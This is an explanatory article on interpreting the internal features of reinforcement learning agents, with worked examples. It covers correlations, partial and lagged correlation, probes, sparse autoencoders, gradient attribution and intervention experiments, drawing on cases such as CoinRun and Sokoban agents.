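# Interpreting the internal features of reinforcement learning agents with correlations and gradient-based causal tests

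## Agents, features and the two kinds of evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually a neural network, by trial and reward. The system receives an observation and chooses an action, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The trained network acting in its environment is called an agent. Such agents play video games, control robots and solve puzzles, and developers train language models in much the same way. An agent computes its actions from thousands of unlabeled internal numbers, called activations, rather than from rules that a person wrote.

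Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside an agent stand for and what they do. These are separate questions, because a number that rises whenever an obstacle comes near may play no part in how the agent avoids it. Researchers usually use correlations in recorded behaviour to work out what a number stands for. To find out what it does, they have to change it, either outright or by a tiny amount, and a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change.

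### An agent and a buzzsaw

In CoinRun, a platform game, a figure runs towards a coin at the end of a level and must jump over any buzzsaw on the way. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent to play it. At every timestep, the agent's network takes in one image of 64 by 64 pixels and produces two outputs. The first is the policy, a probability for each of nine actions. The network computes a score for each action, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. With only two actions, and logits of 2 for jumping and 1 for walking on, the probability of a jump would be e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. The second output is the value function, an estimate of discounted future reward. With their discount rate of 0.999 per timestep, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 times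 as much as a coin reached now.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on interpreting agents, analyses an example in which the figure jumps over a buzzsaw at timestep 20. A rollout is a recording of the whole run, with its observations, activations, actions and rewards.

The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* has no memory, so when a passing enemy briefly covers a buzzsaw, the saw no longer affects the agent's computation. A recurrent agent, like the one in the draft, carries a set of activations, called its hidden state, from each timestep to the next. The hidden state can retain information about the saw while the saw is out of view.

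### Neurons, channels and directions

A feature is any part of the activations that an analyst treats as one internal variable. The smallest is a neuron, which is a single activation. In networks that process images, a channel is often a more natural choice. A channel is a grid of neurons that apply the same filter to different patches, so one channel can mark every place where a saw-like shape occurs. A feature can also be a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons or channels.

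How well channels work as features depends on the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Thirty channels each represented one direction in which a box or the agent would later move. But 29 others mixed two or more such directions, and the researchers found no label that fit another 21.

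Single neurons tend to be harder to interpret. In *Saliency as causality*, most neurons of the hidden state were hard to interpret even in simulated rollouts generated to activate them as strongly as possible. The draft compares this to mixed selectivity in neuroscience, where one cell responds to several aspects of a task. Such mixing is to be expected because reward depends on actions, and later layers use weighted sums of many neurons. A concept can therefore spread over several neurons, and a neuron can represent several concepts, without lowering reward.

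Suppose two neurons have activations (0.8, 0.6) for a buzzsaw and (0.6, −0.8) for a harmless box. The first neuron responds to both objects, but the weighted sum 0.8·n₁ + 0.6·n₂, which measures activation along the direction (0.8, 0.6), is 1 for the saw and 0 for the box.

Analysts find directions in several ways. Dimensionality reduction finds groups of neurons that vary together. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations, such as whether there is a saw ahead, and its weights give a direction. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. None of these methods guarantees that a direction corresponds to a single variable. *Understanding RL Vision*, for example, gives one direction the hand-written label "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

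### The question

Once there is a candidate feature, the counterfactual question is whether another feature, or the action, would have been different if this feature had been different. Making this precise requires choosing the replacement value, the situations in which to apply it, and the output to measure. For example, the vague question "Does the buzzsaw feature matter?" could become "If the buzzsaw feature had been 0 at timestep 20, how far would the jump logit have fallen?"

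Causal inference uses different notation for observing a value and setting it. If *f* is the buzzsaw feature, P(jump | *f* = 0) is the share of jumps among recorded timesteps where *f* was 0. Most of those timesteps have no saw on the screen, so jumps will be rare whether or not *f* affects jumping. P(jump | do(*f* = 0)) is the share of jumps when someone forces *f* to 0 and leaves everything else unchanged, including any saw on the screen. The two can differ because the saw is a confounder, or common cause. It raises *f*, and it may also raise the jump logit through different neurons.

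Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case, and argue that evidence of one kind does not support claims of the next. They regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to check for an agent in a simulator. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, fix the random seed to make the whole run deterministic, then rewind it, for example to timestep 20, change one thing and run it forward again. A robot's run in a real kitchen can't be rewound, so counterfactual claims about it remain inferences.

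### Three routes of influence

Déletang and colleagues write the loop between agent and environment as four functions. With *w* for the state of the world, *o* for the observation, *h* for the hidden state, *a* for the action and ω for the random seed, they are:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$

$$h_t = M(h_{t-1}, o_t, \omega), \qquad a_t = A(h_t, \omega)$$

Influence can travel through this loop in three ways.

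Within a timestep, causal influence runs through the layers, from *o* through *h* to *a*. For example, pixels of the saw activate an early feature, which feeds a later one, which raises the jump logit. A chain of components like this, where changing the first changes the last, is called a causal pathway. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda suggests dividing the network into sensory, analysis and motor parts, though he expects real layers to blur the boundaries.

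The hidden state *h* can carry influence from one timestep to the next. A saw visible at timestep 17 can therefore affect the jump at timestep 20, even if something covers the saw in between.

A causal path can also run through the environment. A jump changes the figure's position, which changes the next image and therefore the activations. *Saliency as causality* gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The action causes the agent's visual neurons to respond, although no connection in the network leads from the action to those neurons.

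An agent that stores information in its hidden state can behave the same as one that stores it in the environment. Déletang and colleagues built a maze in which a floor tile at the start, grass or sand, indicates whether the reward is to the left or right at the far end of a wide corridor. The agent can see only one tile around it. One agent had a recurrent memory and the other had none, yet both chose the correct end in more than 97% of rollouts. The agent without memory did this by walking along the wall on the side of the reward, so that its position stored which side the reward was on. When the experimenters pushed each agent across to the opposite wall midway, the agent with memory still went to the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without memory did so with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

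Gradients can pass through the agent's layers and hidden state, but they usually stop where the action enters the environment, because most game code is not differentiable. One remedy is a learned simulator, a differentiable network trained to imitate the environment.

### Observing, nudging and setting

A correlation between two features measures how they vary together in recorded rollouts. Computing it requires only the network's recorded activations, and the result covers only the situations the agent encountered, weighted by how often they occurred.

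A gradient describes how an output changes when one nudges an internal value. For the jump logit *F* and the feature *f*,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial f} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{F(f+\epsilon) - F(f)}{\epsilon}.$$

The numerator is a causal effect in the ordinary sense. It is the output with *f* raised by ε minus the output without that change, with everything else that enters the computation held fixed. In medicine or economics, researchers can rarely observe both outcomes for the same case. Here, anyone with the weights can compute both, because the network is a known function and can be run again with one number changed. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes this argument for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference value, the baseline, to the actual value.

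The same work contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits *i*, *j* and *k*, and its three hidden neurons hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. Only the neuron with the full sum has a non-zero weight to the output. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first neuron, and if the digits are random and independent, that neuron's correlation with the output is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. But the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron is exactly zero, and changing the neuron's value never changes the output.

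Not everyone accepts gradients as causal evidence. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, holds that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them, and that they "cannot directly provide causal explanations". Much of this disagreement seems to be about the size of the change. For a single input, a gradient gives the exact effect of a very small change to a feature, but people usually want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing the feature.

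Gradient attribution scores use derivatives to estimate how much one variable contributes to another. Suppose the buzzsaw feature adds 3·max(0, *f* − 0.5) to the jump logit, and *f* = 1. The gradient is 3, so extrapolating from it, reducing *f* to 0 would lower the logit by 3. The actual decrease would be 1.5, because the feature has no effect below 0.5. At *f* = 0.4 the gradient is 0, but raising *f* to 1 would add 1.5. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 to *f* = 1 correctly gives 1.5 in this simple case.

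Researchers have to make a large change to learn its effect. An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system run. Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its mean. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, such as a run without a saw, and attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of that replacement.

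Interventions also have a weakness, since the new value may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. To limit this, Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed only what a channel had carried over from the previous timestep and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation. This removed the long-term memory and kept the activations close to those of normal play. Doing this to the 59 channels they had identified as holding the agent's plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To control for the number of channels, they also tried random sets of 37 plan channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

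### The order of work

Researchers usually record, correlate, attribute and intervene in that order, largely because interventions take the most computation. One set of rollouts is enough to compute correlations between all pairs of features, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of an output with respect to every feature. Interventions need a separate forward pass for each component, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out, and fully accounting for interactions would need one for every subset of components, or 2ⁿ passes for *n* components. For the 96 channels of the Sokoban agent, that is about 8 × 10²⁸ passes. Researchers therefore have to use correlations and gradients to choose which features to test by intervention.

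Nanda suggests starting by recording pairs of situations that are nearly the same but lead to different actions. One such pair is the same stretch of level with and without the saw. This helps because most of what the network computes is the same in both situations and can be ignored when comparing them.

Researchers have often stopped before the last step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Among 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. Three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

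Some recent papers apply a stricter rule. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which studies robot policies that follow verbal instructions, counts a feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it produces the same effect in a rollout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a language model trained on mathematics. It adds features to the model from before reinforcement learning to test whether they are sufficient for the new behaviour, and subtracts them from the trained model to test whether they are necessary.

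*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) contains a claim that has been through the last step. The researchers trained probes on a Sokoban agent to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step there again and from which side. They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. In the agent's hidden state, they added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and its vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long one. With the final-layer vectors, the agent solved the level by the longer route in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% with random vectors of similar length, although the random vectors' success rate varied widely between the five sets tried. This supports the claim that, in this agent, the final-layer vectors for where it will step next help determine its route.

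## Finding candidate relationships by correlation

The correlational step uses recorded rollouts to guess what each feature represents and which features are linked. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from recordings that lack variety or from treating thousands of nearly identical frames as independent evidence.

### Recording the rollouts

At every timestep, the analyst stores the activations under study, the logits, the action, the reward, and the simulator's true variables, such as the positions and speeds of the figure and every saw and enemy. The analyst also records each frame's level seed, episode number and timestep, because the statistics below depend on them.

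All of these values have to come from the same moment. If the simulator's variables are recorded just after the action and the activations just before it, every relationship will appear to have a lag of one step. Features can also be displaced in space. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines an agent of the same design as the one Taufeeque and colleagues studied, and reports that some features for a target or box were active one square away from it.

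The levels should vary enough to separate things that usually occur together. If every saw stands on a ledge, a saw feature and a ledge feature will have the same correlations. A trained agent also jumps at nearly every saw, so "near a saw" and "about to jump" are almost the same variable in its rollouts. Some random actions help to separate them. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) replaced the CoinRun agent's choice with a random action 20% of the time. They ran 64 copies of the game for 500 steps and kept nearly 25,000 states.

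Random actions also take the agent into situations it never met in training, where its features may respond differently. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, therefore used no random actions when recording an agent that plays Ms. Pacman, and instead got variety from a 25% chance that the game would repeat the previous action. A reasonable compromise is to use random actions but mark those steps, then check that each correlation still holds without them.

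### Choosing the features

Single neurons and channels are the natural place to start because they require no further training. Using them assumes that the network's own units correspond to concepts, which is true of channels more often than of single neurons.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first component is the unit vector *w* that maximises *wᵀCw*, and each later component maximises the same quantity among unit vectors at right angles to the earlier ones. The method assumes that important variables have large variance. In a platform game, the scrolling background may account for most of the variance, while a saw that appears in 2% of frames accounts for very little. Principal components are useful for compressing the activations of hundreds of neurons into a few dozen numbers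 before another analysis, but labelling each component is risky.

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the matrix of activations *X* by the product of two matrices, *W* and *H*, that have no negative entries. It assumes that concepts add up and never cancel. This suits channels that follow a rectifier, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Hilton and colleagues used the method on CoinRun. Most recurrent hidden states contain both positive and negative values, so the method does not suit them.

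Independent component analysis allows both positive and negative values, but assumes that the underlying variables are statistically independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed. Few variables in a game are independent. For example, enemies often appear near coins, and saws often appear on ledges. The method is better suited to a control task in which the experimenter places objects at random.

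These methods usually return no more features than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders have no such limit. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this matters for robot policies, which represent far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. The autoencoder computes a code *z* from the activations *x*, then a reconstruction *x̂* from the code:

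$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Another version keeps the *k* largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Both versions assume that each concept is absent from most frames. The assumption fits a saw but not the agent's speed, which has some value in every frame.

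What a sparse autoencoder finds also depends on the scale of its inputs. If one direction is scaled up by a factor of 100 and another by 1, errors that were equal before scaling count 10,000 to 1 in the loss. Xiao and Wilson (2026) tested this effect on artificial data with known features in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*. Undoing the scaling raised the match between found and true features from 0.50 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, if the features had been created before the scaling, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 if they had been created afterward. Nobody knows which case a real agent resembles, so it makes sense to train autoencoders both with and without rescaling. It is also worth training from several random seeds, because two autoencoders that behave alike can contain different features (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Features that appear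 in every run are safer candidates.

### Computing the relationships

**Pearson correlation** compares a feature *f* with a task variable *v* over the recorded timesteps:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2 \, \sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}}$$

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. In *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (2021), the output of an agent's recurrent layer correlated at 0.977 with the agent's true hunger and 0.945 with its sickness, averaged over 200 rollouts, although the agent never received either value. Such figures need to be compared with a baseline, such as a step counter's correlation with the same values, because any two quantities that climb steadily through an episode correlate strongly.

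Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose a feature's activation is 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 when the saw is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 squares away. The activation depends on distance, but *r* is 0. Plotting the average activation at each distance would show the peak at 3 squares.

**Lagged correlation** compares one feature with another τ steps later, *r*(τ) = corr(*f*ₜ, *g*ₜ₊τ). For example, if *f* = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and *g* = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the correlation is −0.2 at lag 0 and 1 at lag 2, where four pairs remain. A peak at a positive lag suggests that *f* leads *g*, though something else may drive both. Both values in a pair must come from the same episode, or the end of one level will seem to predict the start of the next. Features that change slowly give a broad peak, which makes the exact lag uncertain.

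**Partial correlation** asks what is left of a relationship once a third variable *z* is accounted for:

$$r_{fg \cdot z} = \frac{r_{fg} - r_{fz}\, r_{gz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{fz}^2)(1 - r_{gz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and correlations of 0.8 and 0.75 with the nearness of the saw. The numerator of their partial correlation is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so their shared link to the saw accounts for the whole correlation. With several control variables, the analyst regresses both features on all of them and correlates the residuals. Partial correlation controls only for the linear effects of recorded variables, so confounding can remain.

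A **linear probe** predicts *v* from all the activations at once, as *w·h* + *b*, with weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Logistic regression does the same for categories, such as the direction of the next move. Probes can find information that no single neuron shows, but their weights are easy to misread. Suppose one neuron's activation is *v* plus noise and another's is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives *v* exactly, so the probe assigns the second neuron a weight of −1, even though that neuron is uncorrelated with *v*.

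High probe accuracy can also have an uninteresting explanation. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, probes explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the agent's value function. The researchers think the probes were probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on, a number that almost fully determines the value because the agent loses reward with each step.

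**Canonical correlation analysis** compares two sets of variables, for example all the hidden activations *X* with all the positions and speeds *V*. It finds the weighted sums *Xa* and *Vb* that correlate most:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b} \; \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\, Vb)$$

The method then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This method is suited to cases where a layer may represent combinations of task variables and nobody knows which combinations to probe for. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) found that the first ten of these correlations all exceeded 0.8 in a maze-solving agent.

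Having too few frames can inflate the maximum correlation, ρ₁. With 200 frames, 128 activations and 80 task variables, ρ₁ will be 1 even if every number is random, because there are more weights to choose than frames to fit. Analysts therefore first reduce each set of variables with principal component analysis, and they compute the final correlations on episodes not used to choose the weights.

### How much evidence a rollout contains

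One frame of a game is nearly the same as the next. Let ρ be the correlation between a feature's value at one timestep and its value at the next, and suppose the dependence fades as ρ², ρ³ and so on over longer gaps. This pattern is called first-order autocorrelation. The mean of *N* such frames is then only as precise as the mean of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \, \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

independent frames. For 10,000 frames at ρ = 0.98, this gives 10,000 × 0.02/1.98 ≈ 101. The formula applies to a mean. For the correlation between two such series, the product of their two autocorrelations takes the place of ρ. If both are 0.98, the product is 0.9604 and the effective sample is about 202 frames. A variable that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the background of the level, supplies one independent value per episode, however long the episode lasts.

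Testing many pairs makes this worse. Searching 1,000 features against 20 task variables takes 20,000 tests, and at a threshold of *p* = 0.05 about 1,000 of them would be positive by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ here. With 202 effective frames, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to pass. Treating all 10,000 frames as independent would lower that cutoff to 0.047, and about half of all unrelated pairs would exceed it.

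The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false hit, which is stricter than necessary for a list of candidates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among the accepted pairs to a chosen level *q*, such as 5%, if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times *q*/*m*, and accepts every pair up to that one. With *q* = 0.05 and 20,000 tests, the hundredth smallest p-value is compared with 0.00025.

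Both corrections need correct p-values, but the formula for them assumes a first-order pattern that real rollouts rarely follow exactly. The analyst can avoid the formula by shuffling the data between episodes. Each episode gets the task variables of another episode, cut to the same length, and the analyst recomputes all 20,000 correlations. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times and records the largest absolute correlation each time to see how large a correlation chance can produce. A real correlation whose absolute value exceeds 95% of those maxima is significant at the 5% level, after accounting for both the number of pairs and the similarity of successive frames. Shuffling single frames would not work, because it destroys that similarity.

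Another option is to reduce each rollout to one number per feature. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for a robot policy, using each feature's highest activation in a rollout to compare successful rollouts with a certain kind of failure. This discards the timing of activations, but each rollout counts as one observation.

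Data for probes should also be split by episode, for the same reason. If a random split puts neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well just because the test frames are nearly identical to frames it was trained on. Where levels repeat, the test episodes should come from levels not in the training set.

### Comparing with simpler explanations

A probe that beats chance may not be evidence of what the agent learned, because the information may already have been easy to read from the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a variable found in the activations by a linear probe should count as a learned representation only if no linear function of the raw input gives the same result.

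This comparison matters for a result in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post about two agents that each have to reach one of three corridors without colliding. Neither agent receives the other's goal. A probe on one agent's memory predicted its partner's goal with an F1 of 0.344 at the start, which is chance level, and 0.903 by the fifth step. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds). By the fifth step, the partner had been walking towards its corridor for several steps, so its position may have revealed its goal. The post does not compare the result with a probe on position alone. When the experimenter added the probe's direction to the agent's memory during play, the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change.

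A second comparison is an untrained network with the same architecture, since random layers can preserve much of the input. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. In a deterministic version of Pong, as few as one to three of the next layer's 64 neurons carried all the information relevant to the task, and removing them reduced the agent to random play. The random image features therefore contained what the agent needed, so finding ball position in a random layer would not be evidence that the layer had learned it.

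Comparison with untrained networks sometimes supports the original finding. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) slightly disturbed trained agents and found that their states returned to a repeating loop, whereas in untrained networks the disturbance grew.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tests whether a sparse autoencoder improves on the network's own channels. The autoencoders were trained on the 32 hidden-state values that each layer holds for each square, with 16 to 64 times as many features as inputs and 4 to 16 features active at once. The interpretable features marked targets, solved and unsolved boxes, and the agent's next move, but single channels already represented all of these. For target squares, the best feature had an F1 of 98.0% and the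 best channel 97.8%. For the next move, features scored 5.9 points lower than channels on average, and probes on all the channels did about as well as single channels. One channel was positive at unsolved targets and negative at solved ones. The autoencoder needed two features to represent this because its feature values can't be negative.

The case for an autoencoder is stronger in a fully connected layer, where concepts have no channels of their own. DuPlessie trained one on the last hidden layer of the Ms. Pacman agent, a deep Q network, which estimates the future reward of each action. The autoencoder had 2,048 features for 512 neurons and allowed 50 to be active at once. About 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 test games, which leaves about 410. If 50 of these are active in each frame, the average one is active in about 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers features that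 are active in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

Some of the rarer features had clear labels. Feature 55 was active in 1.05% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it favoured going up or continuing left over turning back. Feature 1410 was active while the player was losing its last life. It pushed the joystick up and to the right, although the game ignores the joystick at that point. DuPlessie takes this as a sign that the network had learned a concept it had no use for. Those frames show a death animation, so an untrained network might separate them too, but the paper does not test this.

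Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how fully such features cover a concept. Their agent, a transformer, sorts nine objects into four buckets by one of two hidden rules, and is told only whether each move was accepted. They selected features for which at least 80% of activations fell on decisions with a given shape or bucket. In 10,000 held-out samples, at least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, and in all of those involving a given bucket. But the bucket features taken together had a precision of only 51.3%, because each made a few errors on different decisions and these added up. The training loss also rewarded features for predicting the agent's action scores, so it is less surprising that some of them matched its actions.

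One of these features was active when the agent started an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was trying out one of the two rules.

In language models, researchers have mostly studied what reinforcement learning changes. Features from autoencoders trained separately on different stages of training do not correspond to one another, so *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trains one autoencoder per layer on the combined activations from all stages. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about ten features changed substantially over 13 checkpoints. The largest change in mean activation was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. Features for arithmetic operators, step boundaries and mathematical formatting became more active, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active.

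The researchers also ranked features by how steadily they rose with reward, and again found mostly formatting features. This is weak evidence, because anything that drifts in one direction during training will correlate with a rising reward. They got stronger evidence by adding the strengthened features to the original model, which raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% with 2,000 further training steps, so the early features do not account for everything reinforcement learning can do.

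### The list of hypotheses

This step produces a ranked list of claims that an experiment could refute. Correlation is symmetric, so the direction of each claim has to come from the order of computation. Within a timestep, an earlier layer can affect a later one but not the reverse, and across timesteps, the lag shows which feature came first. Nearly identical features should share one entry in the list.

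It is better to rank by the cautious end of a confidence interval than by the correlation itself. An analyst can estimate the interval by drawing whole episodes at random, with replacement, and recomputing the correlation each time. For a recurrent agent that jumps over buzzsaws, with invented numbers, the list might begin like this:

| Rank | Hypothesis | Lag | Correlation (95% interval) | Prediction |
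|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The saw feature raises the jump logit | 0 steps | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.71) | Setting the saw feature to 0 at timestep 20 lowers the jump logit |
| 2 | The saw feature raises a memory feature | 1 step | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.67) | Setting the saw feature to 0 at timestep 17 lowers the memory feature at timestep 18 |
| 3 | The enemy feature lowers the jump logit | 0 steps | −0.58 (−0.75 to −0.34) | Raising the enemy feature lowers the jump logit |

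The third correlation is stronger than the second, but ranks below it because enemies appeared in fewer episodes and the interval is wider.

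## What a correlation between features cannot show

All three hypotheses in the table could be false even if the agent played a million more levels and the correlations stayed the same. More data gives a more precise estimate of a correlation, but quite different causal relationships can produce the same correlation.

### Common causes

Suppose *x* measures how hazardous the next stretch of a level is, and has a variance of 1 across the recorded timesteps. Two features respond to it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, and only the first feeds the jump logit *y*:

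$$f_1 = x + e_1, \qquad f_2 = x + e_2, \qquad y = 2 f_1$$

Each feature has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Their covariance is 1, because *x* is all they share, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The logit is twice *f*₁, so *f*₂ also has a correlation of 0.8 with the logit. But *f*₂ does not appear in the formula for *y*, so changing it does not change the logit. Regressing *y* on *f*₂ gives a slope of 2/1.25 = 1.6, which could be mistaken for a precise estimate that raising *f*₂ by 1 would raise the jump logit by 1.6.

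Partial correlation solves this problem if the analyst recorded *x*. But the analyst may have recorded only a rough substitute for *x*, such as the nearness of the closest saw. If the substitute equals *x* plus noise of the same size as before, its correlation with each feature is 0.8, and the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44. More than half of the false relationship remains. If the analyst recorded nothing related to *x*, all of it remains.

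Common causes are easier to account for in an agent than in a patient. Within a timestep, they can reach two features only through the observation, the hidden state or the random seed, and the analyst can record all of these. But controlling for every activation in the layer before a feature leaves nothing to correlate, because the feature is an exact function of those activations and can't vary once they are fixed. Random perturbations of the feature can supply the missing variation.

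Controlling for the wrong variable can also hide a real effect. Suppose a saw feature raises a memory feature, which raises the jump logit, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. If the relationships are linear, the saw feature and the logit have a correlation of 0.64. Controlling for the memory feature reduces this to 0, and an analyst who took that as a sign of confounding would discard a real causal pathway. All three correlations could be the same if the memory feature instead raised both the saw feature and the logit. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which feature the network computes first.

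### Effects that cancel

A correlation of zero can also be misleading. Suppose a saw feature *f* adds 3*f* to the jump logit, but also activates a braking feature *b* = *f* that subtracts 3*b*. The two contributions cancel, so the correlation between *f* and the logit is zero. This matches the total effect, since changing *f* and letting *b* follow would leave the logit unchanged. But both paths are real, and raising *f* by 1 while holding *b* at 0 would raise the logit by 3.

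A common cause can also hide a total effect. Let *f* = *x* + *e*, with the same variances as before, and let *y* = *f* − 1.25*x*. The covariance of *f* and *y* is 1.25 − 1.25 = 0, but raising *f* by 1 raises *y* by 1. An analyst who kept only strongly correlated features would drop *f*.

Exact cancellation would usually be a coincidence, but a skilled agent can come close to it by doing its task well. For example, an agent might balance a pole in gusts of wind. If the wind pushes by *w* and the agent by *a*, the tilt is *w* + *a*. A good agent chooses *a* = −*w* + *n*, where *n* is a small error independent of the wind, so the tilt is *n*. If the wind has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.1, the wind has no correlation with the tilt, and the agent's push has a correlation of only 0.1/√1.01 ≈ 0.10. Yet changing either push by one unit, with the other held fixed, changes the tilt by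 one unit. As the agent's error shrinks, the correlation between its push and the tilt gets even weaker.

### Missing episodes

Suppose one feature is 1 when the agent has detected a saw early, and another is 1 when the agent is moving slowly. Each feature is 1 in half of all episodes, independently of the other. The agent hits the saw only if both features are 0, and the recording script saves only the episodes in which the agent survives.

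A quarter of the episodes are now missing, and each of the three remaining combinations makes up a third of the data. Each feature has a mean of 2/3, and both are present in 1/3 of the episodes. Their covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9 and the variance of each is 2/9, so their correlation is −0.5. An analyst might conclude that noticing the saw makes the agent speed up. If the script saved a random fifth of the failures, the correlation would still be −0.33.

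Partial correlation can cause the same error in a complete recording. Suppose *f* and *g* are independent features with a variance of 1, and the jump logit is *f* + *g* plus noise with a variance of 1. Each feature has a correlation of 1/√3 with the logit. Controlling for the logit gives *f* and *g* a partial correlation of (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5, even though they are independent.

### Why agents make this harder

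An agent's policy affects which states the analyst can record, whereas an image classifier doesn't affect which photographs are in its dataset. If an agent always jumps well before a saw, its rollouts contain almost no frames of a saw at close range, so the analyst can't tell from them how its features would respond there.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied this problem with agents that steer a small machine whose state they can't see. The state might be whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent chooses some of the symbols, the environment draws the rest at random, and the agent earns a reward if the machine finishes in an accepted state. A probe trained on the agent's own play can be accurate because the network tracks the state or because the agent keeps the machine in only a few states. If an agent kept the machine in one state 95% of the time,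 a probe that always named that state would be right 95% of the time.

Allchin therefore compared the probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common state, and repeated the test on random play. The probes failed to recover the state for 106 of 153 machines on the agent's own play and for 112 on random play, with 102 machines in both groups. The difference was small, but these agents had already visited most of the states. It could be much larger for an agent that avoids most of a level.

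An agent's actions also affect what it observes later, so a feature that triggers a jump will correlate with a feature for being in the air one timestep later. The feature for being in the air may then affect when the next jump happens, so each feature can influence the other.

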